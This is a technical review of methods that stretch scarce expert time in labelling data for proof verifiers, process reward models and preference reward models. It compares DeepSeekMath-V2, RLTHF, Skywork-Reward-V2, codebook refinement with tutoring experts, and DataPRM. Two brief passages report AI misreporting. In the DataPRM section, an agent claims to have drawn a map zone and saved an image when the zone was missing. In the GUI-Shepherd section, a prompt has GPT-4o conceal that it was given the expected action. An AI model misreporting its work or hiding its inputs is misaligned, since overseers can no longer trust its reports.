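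Running more analyses is the only protection against misses. The next table shows what happens to a flawed proof with *n* = 8 and *k* = 2, assuming the analyses are independent, the checks always confirm the real flaw, and no analysis reports a false one.

| Chance that one analysis reports the flaw | Labelled as flawed | Unresolved | Labelled as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |
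| 30% | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% | 38% | 43% |

Experts would therefore mostly see flaws that are moderately hard to find. The models catch the easy ones themselves, and proofs with the subtlest flaws are more likely to be marked correct than to reach an expert.

A larger *n* would solve this if the analyses' errors were independent. With 64 independent analyses, a flaw that each has a 10 percent chance of reporting would escape them all only about once in 850 times. But the analyses come from a single model, and Liu's results show that repeated attempts by one model tend to share their errors. If the verifier has not learned that a theorem fails in a certain case, all 64 analyses may miss the flaw.

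Accepting proofs that survive repeated checks has nonetheless given encouraging results. DeepSeek ran up to 64 analyses on each proof its finished model wrote for competition problems, and experts graded the best proofs. They judged 20 of the 24 problems from three 2024 and 2025 competitions fully solved, and each of those 20 proofs had passed all 64 analyses. For the other problems, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

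The verifier in *QED* (2026), a system for proving open research problems, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and outside specialists in the relevant fields accepted all 17. With so few proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16 percent.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring unanimous approval makes accepted proofs more trustworthy, while a majority vote accepts more of the correct proofs. DeepSeek's rule is a compromise between the two, in which a single objection prevents a score of 1 only if that objection survives its own checks.

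Kong and colleagues also accept a proof only if all eight of their verifier's analyses accept it, but they use expert time differently. They run a verifier several times on each proof and send experts the plausible proofs on which its verdicts vary. Doctoral-level experts produced roughly 2,000 annotations this way for training and the benchmark combined.

These experts keep reading to the end of a proof after they find an error, because a harmless slip may come well before the mistake that invalidates the proof. They separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. This takes more work per proof than labelling only the first error, but it avoids teaching the verifier that a slip in notation is as serious as a false lemma.

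Kong and colleagues also found that the selected proofs were mostly flawed, and worried that a verifier trained on them would reject too many proofs. They had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, which added about 1,200 correct examples. Any pipeline that trains on proofs sent to experts could face the same imbalance.

### What DeepSeek did not publish

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic rule replaced human labelling entirely, so the team must have discarded the unresolved proofs. Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs went to experts before then, and escalation may therefore have played only a small part.

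DeepSeekMath-V2 also does not report how many proofs and critiques the experts labelled or how many hours this took, so readers cannot calculate how much expert time DeepSeek saved. The models did save expert time, since they took over labelling that experts had been doing, whereas Qwen's filter and ActPRM never used experts for labelling.

Shao and colleagues support the quality of the automatic labels with one sentence, reporting that in quality checks the labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't say how many labels were checked or how often the experts agreed with them. The number of checked proofs with a score of 1 also matters, since any missed flaws would be among those.

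Other projects have published more about their checks. For *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), annotators compared an automatic verifier's verdicts with their own on 600 responses, 100 from each of six subjects. The verifier rejects a proof if any of eight reviews is negative, so the team aimed to measure how often it rejects good proofs as well as how often it accepts bad ones. They fixed the sampling method and the verifier's settings before seeing any human labels.

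*ProofVerifier* (2026) groups machine-labelled proofs by problem source, model and method, and has people check up to about 30 proofs in each group. It discards the whole group if the human and machine labels agree too rarely, as happened to one group of Olympiad proofs with 87 percent agreement. This method needs far fewer expert judgements than sending every unresolved proof to a mathematician, but it throws away many correct labels.

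### What people find in disputed items

DeepSeek published nothing about what its experts decided on the proofs its models could not resolve. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people settled disagreements between models and existing dataset labels. In several of these, the model was often right.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had doctoral students in physics review 250 benchmark questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had supposedly answered wrongly. The students found only 12 genuine mistakes by the model. In 143 cases the question or its reference solution was faulty, and in 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer.

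The students saw the question, the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and chose the same category for 71 percent of them. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the question or reference solution and the other blamed the grader. They agreed 89 percent of the time on whether to count the answer as the model's mistake. A third review settled the disagreements.

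For two harder benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues assigned each question to one specialist and asked the specialists to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, which makes a wrong reference less likely to mislead them. The specialists found faults in 51 of 106 questions.

An expert who receives a disputed proof should therefore be able to report that the problem itself is faulty, which DeepSeek's three scores do not allow. If a misprint in the problem leads to a correct proof of a slightly different statement, any of the three scores would be misleading.

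What adjudicators can see may affect their decisions. Two studies of similar tasks, both labeling whether a text is consistent with its source, took opposite approaches to what adjudicators could see.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two of the authors adjudicated disputes between the original labels and the models' labels. They saw the items in shuffled order, without either label. The published error rates imply that they sided with the models in about 46 percent of disputes, ranging from 28 percent on one dataset to 62 percent on another. In disputes where the models were more than 95 percent confident, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. The two adjudicators agreed on 76 percent of items at first and 93 percent after discussion.

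The two adjudicators in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) were also authors on the paper. They saw the original label, the reasons given by two models and the passages that the models considered unsupported. They overturned the original label in 54 percent of 41 disputes on one dataset and 78 percent of 100 on another. When the models agreed with each other against the label, the adjudicators sided with them 71 percent of the time on the first dataset and 87 percent on the second.

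The higher rates may reflect better models or different data as well as the models' explanations, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much the explanations influenced decisions. Atasoy and colleagues say that seeing the explanations can have such an influence. Their tie-break also favours the models. If the adjudicators still disagree after discussion, the two adjudicators, the two models and the original label each count as one vote on the final label. When both models vote against the original label, one adjudicator's agreement is enough to overturn it.

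DeepSeek's experts were in a similar position when they reviewed flaws the verifier had flagged. As a safeguard, some experts could score a few of the same proofs without seeing the verifier's critiques, which would show whether the critiques were changing the reviewers' judgement.

Nahum and colleagues' result also suggests that when a dataset already has labels, experts should first review the items where a model's confident prediction differs from the label. ActPRM instead selects solutions the model is uncertain about, because they have no labels to compare with its predictions.

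All these studies leave out the items on which nobody disagrees. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took 15 benchmark samples and inspected every question for which at least one of several models gave an answer that differed from the label. Among 300 grade-school mathematics questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. They describe such counts as lower bounds, because they did not inspect questions for which every model's answer matched a wrong label.

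## RLTHF and Skywork-Reward-V2: human corrections to machine-labelled preferences

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) report how much human labelling they used, which DeepSeek does not. Neither labels reasoning steps. Both use preference labels, which record which of two answers to a prompt is better. In both systems, models label most of a large dataset and people work on a small part of it.

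A preference label compares two whole answers and has only two possible values. Each pair is independent, so correcting one label doesn't affect the others, whereas a step label depends on the steps before it.

Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. If a label prefers answer A to answer B, the margin m and the probability p that the reward model assigns to the label are

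m = r(A) − r(B)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, and a margin of −3 gives 0.05, which means the reward model's scores strongly contradict the label.

### RLTHF: finding the labels that a reward model rejects

RLTHF relies on a reward model fitting some of its training labels better than others. If most of the machine labels are right, the model learns the pattern behind them. A wrong label conflicts with that pattern, so it tends to get a small or negative margin even though the model trained on it.

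The loop runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. A program trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the pairs by margin.
3. The program finds two sharp bends in the ranked margins. Most labels above the upper bend (the "elbow") are right, while those below the lower bend (the "knee") are much less reliable.
4. People label a batch of pairs from the unreliable end.
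5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the more trustworthy machine labels, and the program ranks the pairs again.

If the elbow is at a margin of 3, the program automatically reverses every label with a margin below −3, because the reward model's scores contradict those labels as strongly as they support the ones above the elbow. People therefore start labelling at −3 rather than at the very bottom of the ranking.

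Two other settings matter a great deal. The program repeats each human label four times in the training data so that the machine labels do not outweigh the human ones. It also drops machine labels near the knee, many in the early rounds and fewer later.

Xu and colleagues tested the loop on two public datasets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 pairs of assistant replies, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The loop ran on a random quarter of each dataset, and the final reward model then labelled the full dataset. Humans labelled 6 percent of HH-RLHF and 7 percent of TL;DR, or roughly 9,700 and 6,500 pairs.

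The loop ran on a quarter of the data, and the human labels covered 24 to 28 percent of the pairs in that quarter. The 6 percent figure therefore depends on having a large dataset. A team with only 40,000 pairs might still need human labels for about a quarter of them.

Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent on HH-RLHF and from 78.8 to 88.0 percent on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues also trained a language model on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the newly trained model won.

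| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |

### Where RLTHF's human labels came from

These experiments used no new human labels. When the loop needed one, the program took it from the existing dataset, so the results don't measure anyone's working time.

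Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions, 25 percent of those in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR. They argued that many of the original labels were wrong and that the errors would be concentrated in the part of the ranking that RLTHF sends to humans. They report that training on the altered labels raised the win rate from 51.0 to 55.7 percent on HH-RLHF and from 59.4 to 60.2 percent on TL;DR.

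Even if most of the reversals were right, they make the test easier. A reward model could already predict the altered labels, so another reward model should match them more easily than it would match real annotators' judgements. The 6 to 7 percent figure is therefore probably optimistic.

Full human labelling of HH-RLHF may not be a demanding standard either. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used about 1% as many labels as its fully labelled baseline. In a small human evaluation, its models beat that baseline with one training method and trailed it with another.

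The comparison with random selection has a different weakness. Xu and colleagues calculate that each human label in RLTHF raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. But RLTHF also repeated the human labels and dropped doubtful machine labels, while the random baseline only mixed human labels into GPT-4o's.

Those two measures, repetition and dropping, account for most of the gain. In a test that started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full loop raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0 to 87.7 percent. Without repetition and dropping, the same number of targeted human labels raised it only to 75.8 percent, and the loop with no human labels reached 75.7 percent. Choosing the right pairs evidently did little by itself. A fair control would use randomly chosen human labels with the same repetition and dropping,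 but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

Xu and colleagues found that spreading the human labels over several rounds beat collecting them all at once by up to 4.2 points, but very small batches had no clear advantage. They recommend about two batches, which would spare experts many of the interruptions that a fully adaptive loop requires.

Errors that GPT-4o makes consistently are the most likely to go uncorrected. If it always preferred the longer answer, the reward model would learn that preference and give the resulting wrong labels large margins. The only safeguard is a check before the first round, in which people look at fewer than 0.1 percent of the pairs (at most 161 for HH-RLHF), drawn from the top of the ranking. This check should reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a narrower bias.

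A small study of grammar correction shows that machine preferences can often be wrong even when the models agree unanimously. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four annotators reviewed 100 pairs that language models had already judged. Where the annotators reached a consensus, it matched the models' label in 77.4 percent of the pairs on which the models had been unanimous and 57.9 percent of those on which they had split two to one.

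### Skywork-Reward-V2: human-verified pairs as examples

Skywork-Reward-V2 did use new human labels. Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million of them to train a family of reward models. The best standard version averaged 85.8 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 percent for the strongest earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger.

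People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. They verified a set of "gold" pairs, while language models labelled the rest. Each round works like this:

1. A reward model trains on the machine-labelled pairs, and a program tests it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, the program retrieves similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more where the reward model did badly.
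3. For each retrieved pair, a second search finds similar gold pairs and puts up to eight of them, with their human labels, into the labelling prompt.
4. Several language models judge the retrieved pair, and the program combines their verdicts into one label.
5. The new labels join the machine-labelled set, any newly verified pairs join the gold set, and the next round begins.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 2 depends on p, the reward model's probability for the human label:

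k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, the search retrieves eight similar pairs. When the model gets a pair right, the search retrieves four if the model gave the correct choice a probability of 0.6, and one if it gave 0.95. The search compares both the conversations and model-written notes on each pair, which include the type of task and what a good answer should contain.

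Each human label therefore has more effect than a single training example would, because it exposes a weakness in the reward model, determines which pairs the models label next, and guides how they label them.

The second stage involves no people, but the human labels still help to filter tens of millions more pairs. Liu and colleagues train a separate reward model on the gold pairs alone. One filter keeps a pair if its original label agrees with this gold reward model and with either the main reward model or the language-model judges.

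Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, verified 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, although Liu and colleagues elsewhere say only that the number was below 500,000. Even 500,000 would be less than 2 percent of the 26 million pairs. This percentage shows how much human labelling they used, but not how much they saved, because nobody could label all 26 million pairs by hand for comparison.

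The annotators were not specialists in every subject they covered. They could consult search engines and leading language models, and for many objective questions a model had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The annotators made the final decision, but if they accepted a model's mistake, the error entered the gold set, and retrieval could then spread it to similar pairs.

Skywork's annotators also prioritised objective pairs that left little room for controversy, and discarded pairs they could not decide. RLTHF looks for the most doubtful labels, while much of Skywork's human effort went into building a reliable set of clear examples.

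### What the human part added

Liu and colleagues measured each component's contribution in the first round only, because repeating the whole pipeline would have taken too many resources. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar gold pairs to the labelling prompt contributed 0.9 points and needs no further human work.

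A second experiment varied the information and tools given to annotators. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding model-written notes brought the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and language models, brought it to 3.2. Most of the gain from human annotation came from people working with tools and detailed guidelines. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and these sets alone produced differences of up to 0.6 points, so the unaided annotators may have added nothing.

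After eight rounds, the human-guided version still scored higher, at 79.0 compared with 74.2 for a version with no human-labelled examples. Liu and colleagues then added back the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, which raised the human-guided score to 83.0 but the other only to 74.5.

That result is surprising because reversing doubtful labels often does harm. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data and found that removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. On HH-RLHF, Yeh and Li reversed the labels with the smallest margins, much as Xu and colleagues did to prepare their human labels. The trained model's average score fell from 6.00 to 5.25, whereas removing such pairs raised it to 6.33.

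Yeh and Li explain that reversing a label helps only if the other answer is better. If both answers are harmful or the question is too vague, neither label is right.

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had people judge samples of the preference pairs that different reward models marked to keep or reverse. These checks suggest when reversal can work.

| Reward models making the choice | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
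|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
| Main and gold reward models | 86% | 92% |

Reversals chosen by the earlier models were not much better than chance, which fits Yeh and Li's results. Those chosen with the help of the gold reward model were usually right. A modest set of human-verified pairs therefore made automatic correction far more reliable. But people disagreed with 14 percent of the labels the final filter kept.

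### What carries over to steps

Developers could apply RLTHF's search for wrong labels to reasoning steps by training a PRM on machine labels, finding the labels it gives the lowest probability, and sending those solutions to an expert. Xie and colleagues already look for labels that conflict with the PRM, but they replace them with the PRM's own scores. Repeating the expert labels and leaving out doubtful machine labels should also work for steps, and RLTHF's ablation suggests that these measures matter as much as choosing which labels an expert checks.

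The method works best when errors in the machine labels are irregular. If completers routinely repair slips such as 36 − 6 = 32, the PRM could learn to score those steps as correct, and then no expert would see them.

Automatic reversal is harder to apply to first-error labels. Reversing a wrong preference label corrects it, unless neither answer is better. But a first-error label for a ten-step solution has eleven possible values, one for each step and one for "no error". Rejecting one leaves ten others, so somebody still has to find the right one.

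A correction can also affect the labels on other steps. Suppose a judge places the first error of that ten-step solution at step 4. If an expert finds an earlier error at step 2, the labels on steps 3 and 4 no longer matter. If the expert finds that step 4 is correct, steps 5 to 10 still need labels, because the judge stopped at step 4. Removing a wrongly flagged error therefore creates more labelling work, which never happens with a preference pair.

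Reading time causes the largest difference, because an expert usually has to read everything before a step to judge it. Suppose a program flags 6 percent of steps, scattered at random over ten-step solutions. An expert who read each affected solution up to its last flagged step would read 28 percent of all steps. Selecting 6 percent of whole solutions would keep the reading close to 6 percent, so a pipeline that uses experts should rank solutions rather than individual steps.

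Long model-written reasoning makes this even harder. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to look for errors in an example. Several found it too long and repetitive to follow, and four could not trace its conclusions back to their premises. The survey is tiny, but it suggests reading effort may grow faster than the number of steps.

An expert may not always need the whole text, however. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models identify the earlier steps each step relies on, then check the step against only those premises. This raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. In the pencil problem, a checker could judge 32 ÷ 2 = 16 from the step that produced 32 alone. Mukherjee and colleagues call this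 kind of mistake an accumulation error, because the division is valid but rests on a wrong premise.

The same approach could shorten an expert's reading, though their checkers were all models. It also depends on finding every premise, and open models found about 90 percent. If a step has three premises and the misses are independent, the expert would receive all three only about 73 percent of the time.

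*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests retrieved examples, which Skywork also uses, on reasoning steps. It gives a PRM similar problems with labelled solutions, similar individual steps, or both. The table shows the average ProcessBench F1.

| Examples given to the PRM | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 59.9 |
| Similar steps | 63.0 |
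| Similar problems | 65.0 |
| Both | 65.8 |

Giving the PRM similar steps added only 0.8 points when it already had similar problems. Steps that look alike can mean different things. For example, p may be a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. Zhu and colleagues therefore search for similar problems first and take steps only from those problems' solutions.

This is encouraging evidence for reusing labelled examples, but it does not show how much the human-labelled ones contributed, because the examples came from both PRM800K's human labels and Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. They also helped a PRM score solutions, whereas Skywork's examples helped models label training data.

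Step labels may not gain as much from general annotators as Skywork's preferences did. Liu and colleagues had their labelling models vote as a panel, which beat the best standard Skywork reward model on the two benchmarks that test objective correctness, by 89.6 to 83.4 percent and 87.8 to 80.0 percent. The panel lost on the other five, most of which involve more subjective judgements. Liu and colleagues also found language models more reliable than the human annotators on mathematics and code.

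Step labels mostly concern objective correctness, so a person probably has to know more than the models to improve them. This requires experts, whose time would cost far more than the 10 to 70 cents Skywork spent on each preference pair.

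## Tutoring transcripts and software agents: experts correct the labelling rules

When Skywork's models labelled a pair, the prompt included similar pairs that humans had verified. An expert's decision affects more labels if it changes the written instructions, because the models apply those to every item. Researchers who classify text call such instructions a codebook, which lists the possible labels with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases.

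*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) tests this approach on transcripts of online mathematics tutoring. It compares three ways of using a few hours of expert time to improve a codebook.

The labels in that study describe what a tutor is doing, such as giving a hint or praising a student's method, rather than whether any reasoning is correct. The line between a hint and an answer is partly a convention, so experts can decide where it falls, but whether a calculation such as 36 − 6 = 32 is correct doesn't depend on their decision. Step labelling also requires some conventions, such as whether a valid step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, and whether a gap in a proof is an omitted detail or a serious flaw. The study's results should apply best to decisions like these.

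### Finding the unclear rules

Two education experts developed the tutoring codebook. Both had doctorates in the learning sciences and long experience of teaching mathematics. They had an initial version by January 2026 and finished the codebook in July. In between, they labelled new utterances separately each week, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. The codebook has 29 labels for tutoring moves and a thirtieth for utterances that fit none of them.

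The task was hard even for the two experts who wrote the rules. When they separately labelled an early set of 825 utterances, they disagreed on 336, or 41 percent.

He and colleagues went back to the initial codebook and had six models from six companies apply it to 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. If capable models read the same rule and choose different labels, the rule may be unclear. The researchers measured disagreement on each utterance with normalized vote entropy:

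D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

*n* is the number of models and *p* is the share of them that chose a given label. The sum runs over every label that at least one model chose. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels.

Suppose a tutor asks, "Did you take away the broken pencils before you divided?" Three models label this as giving a hint, two as prompting a correction and one as probing the student's understanding. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so

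D = (0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431) / 2.585 = 0.56

Other splits among six models give these values:

| Votes | D |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0 |
| 5–1 | 0.25 |
| 3–3 | 0.39 |
| 4–1–1 | 0.48 |
| 3–2–1 | 0.56 |
| 1–1–1–1–1–1 | 1 |

The measure depends heavily on how many different labels appear. A 4–1–1 split scores higher than a 3–3 split, even though only the 4–1–1 split has a clear majority. This suits a codebook with 30 labels, where many competing interpretations suggest a poorly defined category.

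Entropy suits first-error labels less well, because it ignores how far apart the answers are. If three judges place the first error at step 4 and three at step 5, D is 0.39. D is also 0.39 if three choose step 4 and three find no error, which is a much more serious dispute. A team that ranked disputed solutions for experts would probably want a measure that distinguishes these cases.

The researchers also gave each label a disagreement score by averaging D over the utterances that received votes for that label, weighted by the number of votes. "Revoicing" had the highest score, at 0.64, and feedback that an answer is correct had the lowest, at 0.19. They used this ranking to divide the labels into high-, medium- and low-disagreement groups of ten. For each of the three procedures, they chose 12 labels from across the groups and assigned six to each expert.

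### Editing, answering or labelling

In the first procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a new codebook entry for each label after reading the disputed utterances and the six models' votes and reasons. The experts could accept, reject or change each part of an entry. GPT-5.6 Sol had no information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts preferred, so its proposals were guesses.

GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for recurring ambiguities in the disputed cases and wrote six questions about each label, such as what must be present for the label to apply and how to tell it from a similar one. Each expert answered 36 questions without seeing the transcripts or the votes, and GPT-5.6 Sol used the answers to rewrite the entries.

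Finally, each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and wrote a reason for every choice. They saw the surrounding conversation but not the models' votes. The selection program prioritised utterances that added rival labels not yet covered, so the experts did not have to settle the same boundary between labels repeatedly. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the entry for each label the experts had used, with instructions to take new rules only from the experts' reasons.

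To compare the codebooks, the six models used each one to label 4,032 other utterances, for which the experts had agreed on labels during the original project. The accuracies below are averages over eight ways of combining the models' votes.

| Codebook | Hours per expert | Entries open to change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | | | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 0 | 30 | 53.1% |
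| Experts edit proposed rules | 0.9 | 30 | 53.7% |
| Experts answer questions, narrow rewrite | 3.0 | 12 | 58.0% |
| Experts answer questions, wide rewrite | 3.0 | 25 | 60.5% |
| Experts label with reasons | 2.8 | 24 | 64.9% |
| Final, after six months | about 300 (whole project) | 30 | 57.8% |

Editing proposed rules achieved almost nothing. DeepSeek's experts found it useful to review flaws that a model had named, but rules are harder to review because their effects appear only when models apply them to thousands of utterances. People also struggled in an earlier study, *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), in which 20 participants revised labelling instructions with no correct labels to check against. Only 9 had improved the accuracy after four or more rounds.

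Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the codebook on its own did not help, so the gains depended on the experts' decisions. He and colleagues suggest that the final codebook did less well because it was written for people, and a text written by a model may suit other models better. The missing test is to have GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final codebook, which would show how much of the seven-point gap comes from wording.

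Models could not replace the experts' discussions either. In a preliminary experiment, two copies of GPT-4o, by then an old model, debated the 336 early utterances on which the experts had first disagreed. Each copy started from one expert's label. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision on only 52 percent of these utterances.

Some of the gain came from letting each expert decision affect more of the codebook. The narrow and wide rewrites used the same 72 answers, but the wide rewrite could also change other labels that the experts had mentioned. This added 2.5 points, presumably because an expert's answer about one label often helps define where a neighbouring label starts to apply.

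### How much expert time this really took

Comparing three hours with 300 is misleading. The experts had finished the final codebook before they tried any of the three procedures, so the reasons they wrote in 2.8 hours drew on six months of experience with the data. Experts new to the project would probably do worse. The 300 hours are also an estimate each expert made afterwards, and they include labelling thousands of utterances as well as working on the rules.

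The order of the procedures may have favoured labelling with reasons. Both experts edited rules first, answered questions next and labelled last, with one or two weeks between procedures. One said that labelling had deepened their understanding as they went. With only two experts and one project, the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from that of the procedure.

The study gives good evidence for the narrower claim that experts who already know a task can pass much of that knowledge on to models in a few hours, and that they do it better by deciding hard cases than by editing text. The experts also found labelling these cases fairly easy, rating the mental effort at 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5 for editing and 7 for answering questions. But they rated the questions highest for revealing distinctions they had not considered, so questions may be more useful early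 in a project, when experts are still working out the rules.

### How well disagreement predicted difficulty

Disagreement was a good guide to which labels were hard. The next table gives the ordinary F1 score for the labels in each group.

| Disagreement group | Test utterances | Initial codebook | Labels with reasons | Final codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,141 | 0.295 | 0.568 | 0.429 |
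| Medium | 740 | 0.546 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Low | 2,151 | 0.660 | 0.727 | 0.667 |

The high group contains 28 percent of the test utterances but accounts for about 63 percent of the improvement from labelling with reasons. That supports sending experts to the labels on which models disagree most.

The low group is less reassuring, because it contains more than half of the test utterances and its F1 of 0.66 means the models' labels often differed from the experts' even where there was little dispute. Some of these mistakes must be errors the models share, which a search for disagreement cannot find. He and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the experts some labels from the low group, but they still chose disputed utterances within each label.

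### DataPRM: experts check categories of error

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, used expert-checked guidance to produce actual step labels. Their model, DataPRM, is a PRM for software agents that analyse data by writing and running code. Each step consists of the agent's reasoning, its code and the resulting output.

Earlier PRMs made two kinds of mistake on these steps. They accepted code that ran without an error but did the wrong thing. For example, one agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a deforestation map and saved the image, but the zone was missing. The PRMs also penalised useful exploration, such as when an agent guesses a column name in a data file, gets an error, looks up the right name and carries on.

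Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, trained on mathematics, was tested on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. When it chose among 16 solutions to each problem, 29.1 percent of its choices were right. Taking the most common answer, without a PRM, was right 38.0 percent of the time.

DataPRM therefore uses a different labelling rule. A sound step gets 1, a mistake that the agent can correct after seeing the result gets 0.5, and a mistake it cannot recover from gets 0. On the same benchmark, adding the middle score raised the share of right choices slightly, from 39.8 to 40.9 percent.

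The labelling works as follows:

1. A Qwen model labels the steps and gives a cause for each error.
2. An automatic procedure merges similar causes into categories.
3. Human experts check the explanation for each category.
4. The researchers put the checked categories into the labelling prompt as examples.
5. DeepSeek-V3.2 labels the steps for the final dataset of more than 7,000 training examples.

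The experts check each category once, however many steps fall under it, so their work should grow with the variety of errors rather than the size of the dataset. This makes the design attractive when experts are scarce, but Qiu and colleagues do not report how many experts took part, how many categories they checked or how long the checks took. They also do not compare the labels with those from a prompt without the checked examples, so the effect of the experts' checks on the labels is unknown.

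People checked 100 of the machine labels by hand and agreed with 86. With a sample of this size, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 91 percent. If each of the 7,000 training examples carries one label, roughly 1,000 are wrong.

Most of the mistakes were probably mild. The weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts confusing 0 with 1 four times as heavily as confusing neighbouring scores, was 0.83. But Qiu and colleagues do not break the mistakes down by category, and a team would need that breakdown to find a faulty example in the prompt.

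*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for treating correctable mistakes separately. The study identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used websites and office software, and the agents recovered from 725 of those errors without help. A rule that marked every error as equally bad would misdescribe about half of the errors.

Their labelling also shows a more cautious way to use disagreement. Two models annotated the errors separately, and their disagreements determined which runs three researchers examined first and how closely. The researchers still checked every annotation by hand, including those the models agreed on. They could still miss an error that neither model reported, unless something else in the same run prompted them to go through all of it. This approach improves the labels more than it saves time.

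### GUI-Shepherd: people label, a model explains

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a PRM for agents that operate Android phones by tapping, typing and scrolling. An in-house data team labelled each of about 52,000 actions as helping or not helping to complete the user's instruction. GPT-4o wrote only the explanations that accompany the labels.

The paper calls the labellers experts in places but doesn't state their qualifications, and judging whether a tap makes sense probably requires little specialist training. The researchers discarded actions that labellers marked "unsure", so nobody resolved the most doubtful cases.

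The division of work is the reverse of that in the tutoring study, where people wrote the reasons and models did most of the labelling. GPT-4o's explanations also differ from those reasons because they justify a known answer. The published prompt includes the expected action and an instruction never to mention that it was given. Training on these explanations raised the share of actions of the right type only from 80.9 to 81.1 percent when the PRM chose among an agent's possible actions.

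Chen and colleagues had good reason to use people. They trained PRMs on labels from three sources and used each PRM to help an agent choose actions in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks without a PRM.

| Source of labels | Label accuracy | PRM accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
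| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

The middle row is the most relevant to labelling rules. Better instructions alone closed half the gap in label accuracy between GPT-4o and people, at a tiny fraction of the cost of labelling 52,000 actions by hand. The accuracy figures are rough because they come from 100 checked labels. The benchmark has only 116 tasks, and the PRM trained on human labels beat the one trained on labels from the improved prompt by just two tasks. A newer model might also need less help than GPT-4o did.

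### When a rule is wrong

If an expert approves a mistaken labelling rule, every label that models assign with it will be wrong in the same way, whereas mislabelling a single step spoils only one label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, from systematic errors, which distort labels consistently. A model trained on enough data can average out many random errors, but it will learn systematic ones.

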